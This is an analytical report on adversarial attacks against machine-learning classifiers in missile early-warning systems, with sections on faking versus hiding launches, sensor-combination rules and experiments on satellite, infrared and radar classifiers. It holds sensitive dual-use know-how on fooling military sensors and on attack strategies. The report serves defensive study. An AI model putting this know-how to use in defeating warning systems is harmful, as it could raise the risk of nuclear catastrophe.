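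Zhang and colleagues had more success with scrambling, in which the defender shuffles the pixels in a secret order before classification. This made the attacks much less effective whatever the attacker knew about the model, but it also cut the classifier's own accuracy by 20%, because shuffling destroys the patterns among neighbouring pixels that image networks rely on. For a classifier that takes a list of track features, shuffling would reduce accuracy only slightly but would probably add little protection, since a feature such as speed carries the same information at any position in the list.

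Developers who lack data from real launches can simulate launches, as the early missile-discrimination studies did. The effect on transfer is uncertain. An attacker who knows the same physics could build a similar simulator and produce unlimited training data for a substitute classifier, which would make the defender's secret launch recordings less valuable. If the two simulators differed, the attack would be less effective, as it was when Jalwana and colleagues separated the data. The defender's classifier may also learn quirks of the simulator, such as plumes that are slightly too regular, and then give real launches lower scores even without an attack.

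Defenders can also use simulation to practise. They always have white-box access to their own classifier, so they can run the strongest attacks on it and train it on the results. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their digit classifier, its error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its confidence in the remaining errors stayed high. Such training would protect a warning classifier against feasible attacks only if it used changes that could really happen to a launch or its signal. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Defense Department measure attack success on the models it actually uses.

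## Causing a false alarm compared with hiding a launch

An attack on a missile-warning classifier can aim to cause a false alarm or to hide a launch. Mathematically, the two differ only in whether the attack pushes the classifier's score above or below the threshold, but in practice they have little in common. Someone who wants a false alarm has to create a convincing missile signal where there is no missile. A government that wants to hide a launch has to suppress the signal of its own missile, which is bright, moves fast and must still reach its target.

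In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues distinguish "stealth" (hiding an object) from "deception" (faking one), and they examine only stealth. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how hard it is to fake an object.

### What each attacker has to control

An attacker who fakes a launch picks the time and place, needs no missile and may be able to try again after a failure. But the attacker must reproduce every feature the system uses to recognize a launch. The false event must be bright enough, move like a rocket and last long enough for the software to form a track. To cause a strategic alarm, it must also look threatening, because a perfect imitation of a routine test flight would produce a launch report but no alarm.

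An attacker hiding a launch starts with a real missile and knows exactly when and where it will fly, but can change little about its signal without changing the missile itself. Rehearsing is also awkward, because a flight test would let the defender's satellites record the disguise without showing the attacker how the classifier scored it.

The two attackers also differ in how consistently they must fool the classifier. Suppose the classifier scores a track 20 times while the engines burn, and an attacker has a 90% chance of fooling it each time. If the system reports a launch as soon as one score crosses the threshold, an attacker hiding a launch must succeed all 20 times, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%, if the scores are independent. An attacker causing a false alarm must succeed only once. If the system waits for several high scores in a row, the attacker causing a false alarm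 needs an unbroken run of successes, and the one hiding a launch can fail a few times. The 12% is probably too low, because successive scores for one missile are closely related. A disguise that works in the first seconds will probably keep working until something changes, such as one stage burning out and the next igniting.

An attacker who fakes a missile wants the crew to notice it, whereas one who hides a launch does not. The fake is exposed when nothing lands. If the crew recognises it sooner, they have a recorded example of the attack. Zhang and colleagues note that false positives can give a defender a ready-made set of adversarial examples for training. They estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and that installing the new software then takes hours. A faker who stays anonymous may lose nothing more than the use of that method.

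If an attempt to hide a launch fails, the other side sees the missile and may also learn that the attacker tried to conceal it. If the attempt succeeds, the impact still reveals the launch. Zhang and colleagues think that defenders are at a disadvantage in spotting attacks that cause false negatives, because these attacks are designed to go unnoticed. In missile warning, this applies best to test flights, which don't hit the defender's territory. A country could miss a rival's disguised test and keep using the same vulnerable classifier for years.

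### How the rule for combining sensors shifts the burden

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of two sensors, independently. If the system reports a launch only when both sensors detect one, an attacker trying to cause a false alarm must fool both, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. An attacker trying to hide a launch needs to fool only one, and the chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the system reports a launch when either sensor detects one, the chance is 19% for causing a false alarm and 1% for hiding a launch.

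| Rule for reporting an attack | Faker's chance | Hider's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two sensors | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two sensors | 19% | 1% |
| Any two of three sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With three sensors and a majority rule, each attacker has to fool at least two sensors and has a 2.8% chance of success. No two-sensor rule does as well against both attackers. The 10% chance of fooling each sensor is only an illustration, and a real attacker would face different odds for each sensor and each goal.

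The American procedure mixes the first two rules. According to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), operators convene a missile display conference to investigate when one sensor system indicates a launch. If a second system corroborates the first, they convene a threat assessment conference, and a high-confidence assessment brings in the president. An attacker hiding a launch can therefore prevent corroboration by fooling one sensor, which is the 19% case, but operators will still investigate the other sensor's report. Preventing any report requires fooling both sensors, which is the 1% case.

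An attacker trying to hide a launch might settle for delaying the warning rather than preventing it. If the satellites miss the exhaust plume and a radar detects the missile later, the defender loses the minutes in between.

The rule may also change with the political situation. Barrett and colleagues assume that leaders would need evidence from both satellites and radar before launching in response in calm periods, but that one of the two would be enough in a crisis. They concede that outsiders disagree about this and that governments may deliberately cultivate the uncertainty. If the assumption holds, a crisis would raise the faker's chance from 1% to as much as 19% and lower the hider's from 19% to 1%. Strategic Command's instruction similarly loosens a check in a crisis, when a site commander in the regional system may drop the second release action.

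Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia using American records of false alarms from 1977 to 1983 and a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events and failures that would lead to a disaster. They modeled false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that the alarms occur at random at a constant average rate. This assumption suits alarms caused by faulty chips or odd weather, but not alarms caused by an attacker, who can choose when to act. If crises took up 1% of the time, only about one random false alarm in 100 would fall in a crisis, whereas an attacker could time every one to do so. The deliberate trigger in the model is a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles an attack by the other country, and the team kept its treatment of this simple partly to avoid helping terrorists.

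Earlier models also focused on accidents and reliability. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, built a graphical model of the early-warning system after six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies for responding to an attack, including launching only after impact and launching under attack. They argued that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning information is. An adversary who can lower that reliability at a chosen moment would complicate any such comparison.

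### When sensors fail together

The 1% figure depends on the two sensors being independent. Suppose that fooling one sensor raises the chance of fooling the other from 10% to 50%, perhaps because the same kind of software interprets both. Under the rule that both must agree, the chance of faking a launch rises from 1% to 5%, while the chance of hiding one falls only from 19% to 15%. If the sensors always failed together, every figure in the table would be 10%, and the extra sensors would provide no added protection.

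Zhang and colleagues use a fatal accident to test the idea of independence. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

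Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, lidar detected her as an unknown object. Over the next four seconds, the label changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. At each change, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict that a bicycle would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

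Zhang and colleagues say that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her. They conclude that a case that is unusual for one sensor can also be unusual for another, which would defeat a majority vote. They also infer that the car did not fuse its sensor data and instead trusted each sensor in turn. The NTSB, however, reports that the car classified objects by fusing data from all three systems, with a priority scheme that favoured some sensors over others and recent observations over old ones. The investigators had the company's data and its account of the design, so their version is better. It also makes the accident more worrying for anyone who relies on fusion, because the car failed despite using it.

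The radar and the lidar both detected something in the road, and the system tracked her until the crash. The classification failed, and so did the shared software that used it. The two-sensor calculation leaves that software out. If two sensors feed one program, and an attacker can fool the program itself 5% of the time, the faker's chance of success under the strict rule rises from 1% to about 6%. Adding a third sensor to the same program would hardly help, because nearly all of that 6% comes from the program.

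Uber's precaution against false alarms made things worse. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. In the crash, the suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up only about one second before it.

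One car accident cannot give a failure rate for satellites and radars, and nobody was trying to deceive the car. The American warning sensors are also far more separate than sensors on one vehicle, and people compare their reports, though that separation can decrease. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the same approach for military sensor fusion. Keeping that history forces an attacker to sustain an error, when occasional confusion might otherwise be enough.

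China may be moving towards shared software. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reviewed Chinese military and technical writing and found much interest in using machine learning to merge data from several sensors into one verdict on whether an object is a missile. Merging reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor breaks. But operators who receive a single confident answer may no longer be able to tell which sensor it came from, and would then lose the independent second check that dual phenomenology provides. Richter and Tom acknowledge that such research does not prove that China lacks a two-sensor requirement, and that outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence.

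A merged score can also let a high score from one sensor make up for a low score from another. Suppose a heat sensor and a radar each give a score from 0 to 1, and an event scores 1.0 on heat and 0.2 on radar. The event would pass a rule that the average must exceed 0.5, since its average is 0.6, but fail a rule that both scores must exceed 0.5. A trained classifier could learn that heat without a radar echo is suspicious, but it would also have to learn when a missing echo is normal, because radars often detect nothing in the first minutes of a real flight. Richter and Tom suggest that separate assessments for each type of sensor would be evidence of a real double check.

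### Filters, detectors and floods

A classifier's role in the warning chain largely determines which attack it encourages. A filter like the Space Force's False Track Reduction tool, which Sodders describes, can only remove tracks. An attacker who defeats it to cause a false alarm faces the same task as before the filter existed, which is to get the older software to form a track and then convince operators who are used to dismissing false ones. An attacker trying to hide a launch gains more, because one wrong rejection can remove a real launch that the older software had found and an operator would otherwise have examined.

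A detector that promotes weak signals has the opposite effect if it runs alongside the older software and can only add detections. An attacker who makes it miss a faint missile leaves the defender no worse off than without the detector, but one who makes it promote harmless clutter creates a track that the older software would never have formed. If a learned detector replaces the older software, or a single classifier both promotes and discards signals, an attacker can use it either to hide a missile or to create a false track. Knowing whether a new component can add or remove the existing system's detections is therefore more useful for evaluating it than knowing its accuracy.

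An attacker can also use false alarms to hide a launch. Zhang and colleagues note that a large number of false positives would tie up the people who check detections, at least until the defender had to ignore the AI system altogether. Each fake only has to take up someone's time, so none needs to be convincing enough to start a war.

According to the Space Force's figures, its filter would remove about 174 false tracks a day. To cancel that benefit, an attacker would need to add as many false tracks that get past the filter. Creating that many convincing events in front of a satellite would take enormous effort. An intruder who could insert data directly into the computers could easily add that many, but could probably also do more serious harm than wasting the operators' time.

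Raising the threshold is the obvious response to a flood of false alarms, but it also makes launches easier to hide. In the earlier example, a threshold two standard deviations below the average launch's score missed 2.3% of launches. Raising it by one standard deviation increases that to 16%, and a disguise that lowers a missile's score by one standard deviation has the same effect alone. With both changes, the average disguised launch scores right at the threshold, so the system misses half of disguised launches.

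Crews may also stop the flow of reports. The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses covers sites in the regional warning system that keep producing false reports because of a system problem. Such a site must prevent further releases, if necessary by disabling its dissemination systems until someone corrects the problem. A deliberate flood of false reports could look like a computer fault and trigger the same shutdown, which would also stop the site's genuine reports. Other sites that receive satellite data could take over, unless the false tracks came from the scene the satellites observe and so appeared at every site.

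A flood of false alarms has a serious drawback for anyone planning a surprise attack, since the sudden rise is itself a warning. Crews might check more carefully, and commanders who suspected an attack might lower the threshold. Causing false alarms seems more promising as a slow campaign that leads operators to distrust one sensor or one kind of track. That would take patience and give the defender many examples for retraining.

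An attacker can benefit from causing false alarms even without hiding a launch. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) mathematically models several potential attackers facing one defender. The defender receives an unreliable signal of whether an attack has occurred and who is responsible, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because a defender who trusts the signal is more willing to act on it. By the same logic, adding false alarms makes the defender hesitate to retaliate, which makes attacks more attractive.

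In Baliga and colleagues' model of cyberattacks, by contrast, better detection can backfire. If the additional attacks it reveals are hard to attribute, the defender worries more about punishing the wrong party and becomes less willing to retaliate. This result applies poorly to missiles fired from a known silo field, whose origin is plain, but better to missiles from submarines and to launches that exist only as false data.

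### Who gains from each attack

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) argues that different adversaries would favor different attacks. A nuclear peer of the United States would be more likely to hide a launch, because a late or confused warning leaves Washington less time to decide and makes a first strike more effective. A weaker state or a terrorist group would be more likely to cause a false alarm, perhaps to make the United States look reckless or to start a "catalytic" war, in which a third party tricks two nuclear powers into fighting each other.

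Falcone and colleagues use "spoofing" to mean putting false data into computer systems. An intruder doesn't need an adversarial example to do this if they can insert a false missile into the data after the classifier has finished. The argument about motives applies to both spoofing and adversarial examples. However, a terrorist group might conceivably break into a network, whereas creating a false missile for satellites and radars to detect would require far more equipment and knowledge.

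A third party seems to have more reason than a peer to fake an attack on the United States. A peer that staged a convincing attack from its own territory would invite retaliation, while a third party could hope that somebody else took the blame. Baliga and colleagues extended their model to attackers who imitate one another and found that the states most likely to be imitated are aggressive ones and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. A faker hoping to start a catalytic war would have the same reasons to imitate a major nuclear power.

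The case that a peer would try to hide a launch is weaker, because a first strike against a large arsenal needs many missiles. If each of 100 missiles had an independent 90% chance of escaping the classifier, the chance that all 100 escaped would be about 0.003%. On average ten would be detected, which is more than enough for a warning. A disguise that works on one missile would probably work on others of the same type, so the real chance of hiding them all could be much higher. But the attacker would then be relying on one untested disguise in a nuclear war. A peer is more likely to benefit from delay and doubt than from complete concealment, and delay is what Falcone and colleagues have in mind.

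The same arithmetic makes hiding more attractive for small attacks. A regional power firing one missile at a base has to hide only one launch, and in theatre warning there may be no radar check before impact. A weaker state might even get some concealment without trying, since Falcone and colleagues warn that a classifier trained too heavily on Russian and Chinese missiles could misclassify a new North Korean one. Their distinction between peers and weaker actors therefore applies best to strategic attacks and to deliberate manipulation.

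Whether it is easier to cause a false alarm or hide a launch also depends partly on which error the defender fears more. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the main concern was false negatives, unlike among American military analysts. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman 2018) treated this concern as a feature of China's nuclear posture. A country that fears missing an attack has reason to keep its warning threshold low and to act on a single sensor, the conditions that most help someone faking an attack. Someone trying to provoke a war between China and the United States might therefore find it easier to raise the false alarm on the Chinese side. Falcone and colleagues leave out this possibility because they consider only American warning.

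### Deciding under attack without launching at once

Falcone and colleagues want to change the decision that follows a warning so that either attacker could achieve less. Since 1979 the United States has kept the option of launching under attack, in which the president may order retaliation before enemy warheads arrive. Falcone and colleagues estimate that about 30 minutes are available and that the launch sequence takes at least five, which leaves at most about 25 for detecting the missiles, assessing the report, reaching the president and deciding. They imagine a sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate a machine-generated warning and can no longer see the raw data behind it.

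Their alternative, "decide under attack", comes from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president would respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike. If the warning proved false, the president could cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president or cut communications, the forces would still carry out the order. Someone faking an attack would have to sustain the deception until the delay ran out, after the predicted impacts had failed to occur. A peer state hoping to prevent a US response by creating doubt would gain less, because the president could order retaliation without first being certain.

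The proposal does less against an attacker who hides a launch completely, because a president who receives no warning has no occasion to give the delayed order. Retaliation would then depend on the weapons and commanders that survived. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike, which would make concealment less valuable to the attacker. But those missiles would be of little use unless someone with authority to launch them also survived.

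Falcone and colleagues also admit that an attacker might fake a warning across several systems, wait for the president to give the delayed order, and then disrupt communications so that nobody could cancel it. They reply that other channels should still work, because no bombs would have damaged the communications network after a false warning. That is probably true, but under the proposal the launch goes ahead unless someone cancels it. Cutting communications after a false alarm could therefore prevent a cancellation, whereas under the existing policy it stops a launch order from getting out. This makes the reliability of the cancellation channel as important as that of the warning.

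Critics also object that delay could weaken deterrence. An analysis from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes a tension in nuclear command between the risk of deliberate nuclear use and the risk of accidents, so proposals to reduce one have to be judged by their effect on the other. Whether "decide under attack" is an improvement depends largely on what an enemy would believe. If the enemy expects a delayed order to be carried out as surely as a prompt one, delay removes much of the opportunity to provoke a launch by faking an attack and does little to weaken deterrence. But if the enemy thinks a president who waits may never retaliate, delay makes a real attack more tempting.

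## Computer experiments on satellite, infrared and radar data

Researchers have often fooled classifiers of satellite photographs, infrared images and radar data by changing some of the numbers in recorded sensor data. To do this to a real warning system, an attacker would have to break into its computers. In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues regard a digital attack with full knowledge of the classifier as the attacker's best case. These experiments can reveal a weakness in a classifier, but they don't measure how hard it would be to exploit that weakness from outside the system.

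The experiments used pictures of buildings, vehicles and pedestrians; infrared images of small warm specks; and radar recordings of hand movements. A missile-warning feed is a stream of measurements in which objects appear, move for a few minutes and almost always turn out not to be missiles. The less a dataset resembles that stream, the less its results apply to missile warning.

### Satellite photographs

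Most early research on adversarial examples attacked single images, but a satellite photographs the same place repeatedly. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether one fixed pattern could keep fooling a classifier as the vegetation, light and weather changed. The test used 66 scenes from Functional Map of the World, a public collection of satellite images that sorts places into 63 categories by use. Each scene had at least eight usable images, and the classifier had labelled all of them correctly.

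In a white-box attack, the team designed an opaque square of coloured tiles for each scene, placed it over the centre of the image and tried to make the classifier choose a particular wrong label, such as "hospital" or "crop field". It designed some squares using only the first image of a scene and others using the first four.

| Width of square | Images used in design | Chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
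|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

The attacker's success rate rises sharply with the number of images seen in advance, perhaps largely because the rates seem to cover every image of a scene, including those that the team used to design the square. If a scene has eight images, a square that works only on the images used to design it would succeed on 12.5% of the scene's images when designed from one and 50% when designed from four. The reported rates are so close to these that the square may rarely have produced the chosen label on later visits.

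The squares also caused other errors on images not used to design them. Even the smallest square designed on a single image produced a wrong label 38% of the time. Some of these errors may have little to do with the design, because a square 30 to 50 metres wide covers up whatever the classifier was relying on. The effect could also be fragile. One square made the classifier label a helipad as an office building in the first image, but the classifier labelled it correctly in the second, which looked much the same. The images of a scene did not line up perfectly, so the square's position shifted slightly between them.

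Czaja and colleagues also made the conditions easy for the attacker by keeping only images taken from nearly overhead, with little cloud and a high sun. The attack worked less well on large scenes, where the square filled fewer pixels of the resized image. An attacker trying to alter how a launch looks from a distant orbit would have very few pixels to change.

The classifier labeled each image separately, without using images from earlier visits. Even with the most effective squares, it labeled about a third of the images correctly, or two to three out of eight. An analyst or program comparing the eight labels would notice that they disagreed. The developers of the image collection had built classifiers that process a whole sequence, but Czaja and colleagues chose the simpler kind because it was about as accurate.

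Researchers have since turned to *object detectors*, which find and label individual objects in a larger scene. Zhang and colleagues at RAND trained three detectors on different collections of overhead images and used white-box attacks to design patches to hide a Jeep. In software, the patches cut the detection rate to nearly zero for all three detectors, but they were much less dependable outdoors. Work up to 2026 has made patches smaller and adapted them to newer detectors, but it still deals mainly with aircraft, ships and vehicles, which have shapes and surface details that a detector can learn.

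A missile's exhaust plume seen from a great distance has almost no such detail. It also changes from second to second, whereas the images in Czaja and colleagues' scenes were typically days or more apart. Frequent images favour the defender when the goal is concealment, as repeated scores of one missile do. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a patch that works in 99% of frames would still let a detector identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, often enough for software to follow it. The calculation assumes that the patch's failures are evenly spread, which is doubtful when successive frames are almost identical.

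The balance of categories differs too. Czaja and colleagues tested only pictures that showed one of the 63 categories, such as hospitals or helipads, and that the classifier had already labelled correctly. The test included nothing like the thousands of uninteresting events that a warning system has to reject each month, so a low error rate on it does not show how many false launches a classifier would report.

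### Thermal images of vehicles and people

Infrared classifiers detect heat, as warning satellites do, but most public experiments use cameras much closer to the target. In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) used Comanche, a set of military infrared images showing ten types of target from 72 angles. Their detector distinguished small cut-outs of targets from cut-outs of background with 99% accuracy. They then concealed the targets with a white-box attack that altered only the area around each one. Accuracy fell by more than 40%, although an expert could still recognise the targets.

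The smallest pixel changes had almost no effect, and accuracy fell steadily as Osahor and Nasrabadi allowed larger ones, so the "more than 40%" drop is not the result for one standard level of attack. The 99% starting accuracy may overstate how good the detector was, because they divided the cut-outs between training and testing at random, and the detector had already learned from other pictures of the same ten targets.

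Attackers can fool a thermal detector without knowing how it works if they can query it repeatedly and see its outputs. In software tests on pedestrian detectors, *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) reports success rates of 87% to 100% for three kinds of simple shape. The most effective kind needed fewer than three queries on average, and the least effective needed 113. Attackers cannot use this method on a warning classifier whose outputs are secret.

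*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports an attack that conceals people better than earlier ones. The paper also proposes standard measures because previous studies evaluated attacks inconsistently. Success rates from different papers on thermal images are therefore hard to compare, and a higher rate in a newer paper does not by itself show that attacks have improved.

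### A defence based on relative heat

Most defences against these attacks come from research on ordinary photographs. In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to base a defence on a property of infrared images. The brightness of a car or a person in a thermal image changes with the weather and the time of day, but which of the two is brighter often stays the same. Attacks that make small changes to the pixels usually leave that order intact.

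To find out which orderings are reliable, they assume that the brightness of each type of object follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The stability of the order between types 1 and 2 is then

φ = |1 − 2Φ(−(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))|,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two types are equally bright on average, φ is 0 and the order is a coin toss. If the gap between them is half the combined spread, φ is 0.38, and if the gap is twice the spread, φ is 0.95. During training, the detector practises on attacked images. The method gives more weight to images in which the objects the detector finds come out in the wrong order of brightness, and to images whose orderings are stable.

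Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three public sets of street and traffic images, against white-box attacks and ordinary blur and noise. They report that it improved accuracy on clean images and under attack. With one detector on one dataset, its average result was 9.0% better than the next best defence. This gain is useful, but it partly reflects the weakness of the other defences, which were based on methods designed for visible light.

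The idea might carry over to missile warning, where a rocket plume is usually far hotter than its surroundings. Zhao and colleagues show that an ordering survives as long as the attack shifts the two brightnesses by amounts that differ by less than the natural gap between them. That gap is wide for a bright plume over dark ground, but it may be small or even reversed for a faint plume beside sunlit cloud, where a warning system most needs help. An image from a warning satellite might also contain only one object and its background. The only ordering would then be that the object is brighter than the background, which any simple detector already uses. The ordering also does not guard against a false alarm from something that really is hot.

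### Small, faint infrared targets

The public research closest to launch detection concerns *infrared small targets*. By a common definition, such a target covers fewer than 81 pixels in a 256-by-256 image, or about 0.12% of the picture. An object that small has little shape or texture, and the detector has to identify which pixels belong to it. Learned detectors now outperform hand-designed ones. *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared five older methods, which found 62% to 79% of the targets on average, with five learned ones, which found 93% to 95%.

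The word "adversarial" is common in this field but often unrelated to attacks. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey, uses it for training in which two networks improve each other by competing. One detector in the survey has one part that deals with missed targets and another that deals with false alarms. This training does not necessarily make a detector harder to fool.

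In *Adversarial Defense Technology for Small Infrared Targets*, Yu, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried seven attacks on infrared target detectors, some white-box and some black-box. They used 1,367 images and set aside a fifth, about 273, for testing. They limited the change in each pixel to about 3% of its range, half of what Wang and colleagues allowed in their benchmark on photographs. They chose this limit because smaller changes had no significant effect on the detectors and much larger ones were obvious to the eye.

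The attacks aimed to make the detector's output as wrong as possible, whether by hiding real targets or creating false ones. In the example that Yu and colleagues examined, both errors occurred at once. Inside the network, the signal from the real target almost disappeared, and new signals resembling targets appeared elsewhere. The researchers say that common attacks often leave isolated points of noise that look like small targets. This is some of the most direct public evidence that an attack on an infrared detector can produce false detections as well as missed ones, but it doesn't show whether those false points would look like a launch.

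The defence is a filter meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the detector. Yu and colleagues trained it using two competing networks, one to estimate the perturbation and the other to evaluate the result. Across five detectors, the filter restored more than 75% of the original score under every attack. On unattacked images, it lowered the score by up to 7% in the worst case and by 5% or less in the others. The attacks apparently targeted only the detectors, so the test does not show how the filter would perform against an attacker who knew about it and designed the perturbation to survive it.

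The score is *intersection over union*, the number of pixels that the detector's answer shares with the true target, divided by the number that either of them covers. For very small targets, slight errors in position lower this score sharply. If a target is three pixels square and the detector marks a square of the same size one pixel to the side, the two share 6 pixels and together cover 12, so the score is 50%. Yet the detector has found the target and would give a warning system nearly the right position. A large drop in the score can therefore mean either that the detector missed the target or only that it marked the outline slightly out of place.

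Researchers also disagree about how easy small targets are to attack. Yu and colleagues say that most attacks work well on them, because the target fills few pixels and barely differs from the background. But Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Object Detection Adversarial Attack for Infrared Imagery in Remote Sensing*, developed a new attack because existing ones had done poorly on small targets. Both views may be right, because an attacker who can alter the whole image has thousands of background pixels to use, while one who can alter only the target has a few dozen at most. A government disguising its own missile is much closer to the second case.

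### Noise without an attacker

Infrared detectors can fail badly even when nobody is attacking them. Liu and colleagues added ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, blur, changes in contrast and image compression, to three standard sets of small-target images. They measured the share of the overlap score that each detector lost:

loss = (clean score − disturbed score) / clean score.

Averaged over the disturbances, the performance of five existing detectors fell by 41% to 48%. The most common kind of random noise did much more harm, reducing it by 73% to 81%. Random noise and designed perturbations are thus less distinct problems for faint targets than for photographs, which had led researchers to expect that a classifier would withstand random noise and fail only against a designed perturbation. A missed launch in such a system would be poor evidence of an attack, since ordinary sensor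 noise could have the same effect.

To make a detector more robust, Liu and colleagues paired it with a second network that picks the disturbances most harmful to it, then trained the detector on them. They report a gain of about 22% in overlap across the disturbances. On clean images, both versions of their system had slightly higher overlap than the best existing detector but about twice its average false-alarm rate, at 19 to 20 against 9.65 (by the field's usual convention, false pixels per million).

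At a rate of 9.65 false pixels per million, a sensor that recorded a million-pixel image every ten seconds would take 8,640 images a day and produce about 83,000 false pixels. The more robust detectors would produce roughly twice as many. A system that joined detections into tracks would discard nearly all of them, because random false pixels do not move like a missile. Still, a defence that looks better when measured by overlap could create a good deal of extra work in a warning system.

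### Empty skies and moving specks

In Yu and colleagues' dataset, 66% of the images contain one target, 31% contain two and 3% contain more, so none are empty. Nearly all the scenes a warning sensor records contain no launch, and even among the events that reach the crews, the Space Force counts about 1,200 false ones for each real one. An experiment without empty images cannot measure how often a detector would report a target where there is none, with or without an attack.

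Some researchers who study infrared target detection have begun to address this gap. *Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (2025) compares two detectors at the same low threshold and concludes that tests should include scenes with no target. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that the usual measures treat pixels and whole targets separately, and that the emphasis on overall scores hides the kinds of error a detector makes. This criticism is stronger for missile warning, where one average score could hide the fact that a detector with few false alarms misses a particular type of missile.

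Yu and colleagues' attacks also changed single images. A false point becomes a false track only if it reappears in the next images along a plausible flight path. Suppose an attack puts one false point at a random position in each 256-by-256-pixel image, and the software forms a track only if each of the next four images has a point within a predicted five-by-five-pixel square. The chance of that is (25/65,536)⁴, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Attacking images separately would therefore produce many false detections but almost no false tracks.

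An intruder could line up the false points across the whole sequence, but could just as well insert a false missile directly. To hide a real target, by contrast, an intruder who knows where it is could apply the same small perturbation to it in image after image. The result would depend on how the tracking software handles gaps in detection, which single-image experiments do not test.

### Radar images of vehicles

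Radar research has a standard dataset, MSTAR, which makes results easier to compare. This public Air Force collection contains *synthetic aperture radar* (SAR) images of ten kinds of army vehicle. SAR combines echoes gathered along a moving sensor's path into a detailed image. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, trained three classifiers on MSTAR and tried to make them misidentify vehicles by simulating one, two or three small reflecting objects, known as scatterers, on each vehicle. They tailored the scatterers to each classifier.

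| Scatterers added | AConvNet | AlexNet | LConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| One | 47.7% | 41.7% | 37.8% |
| Two | 15.5% | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| Three | 8.0% | 17.1% | 12.8% |

The figures show each classifier's accuracy. Guessing among ten vehicles would give about 10%, so three scatterers made the classifiers almost useless. Ye and colleagues consider scatterers more realistic than changes to every pixel, because an attacker could in principle attach objects to a vehicle without breaking into the radar's computers. They add that people may not notice the change, because SAR images are hard to read.

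RAND's experiment with corner reflectors had less alarming results. A corner reflector is a cheap metal shape that sends radar waves back towards their source and appears as a bright spot in the image. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find vehicles and identify their types in a set of larger scenes made by pasting MSTAR vehicles onto radar backgrounds. They measured its *mean average precision*, which is high only when the detector puts its boxes in the right places, labels them correctly and makes few high-confidence false detections.

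The detector scored 57% on the unaltered scenes. When the team simulated a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32%. Reflectors at random positions left it at 57%. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56% on them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, because the defender can remove the weakness by retraining the detector, and until then the bright spots attract attention.

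The study was about hiding and did not set out to test false detections, but its random placements offer a hint about them. If the detector had often mistaken a lone reflector for a vehicle with high confidence, its precision should have fallen, and it did not. The hint is weak because nobody designed those reflectors to look like vehicles. Someone trying to create false vehicles would choose the shape and arrangement more carefully.

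Ye and colleagues' attack was far more effective than RAND's because they searched for scatterers that would mislead the particular classifier, while RAND's main test put the same reflector at the same place on every vehicle. The retraining result is limited for the same reason, since the detector learned to cope with one fixed change. An attacker who saw the defence could design another, and the defender would have to retrain again. RAND's team tried to optimise the positions of three reflectors, but the published search method they used tended to get stuck, so they instead tried many positions for a few images.

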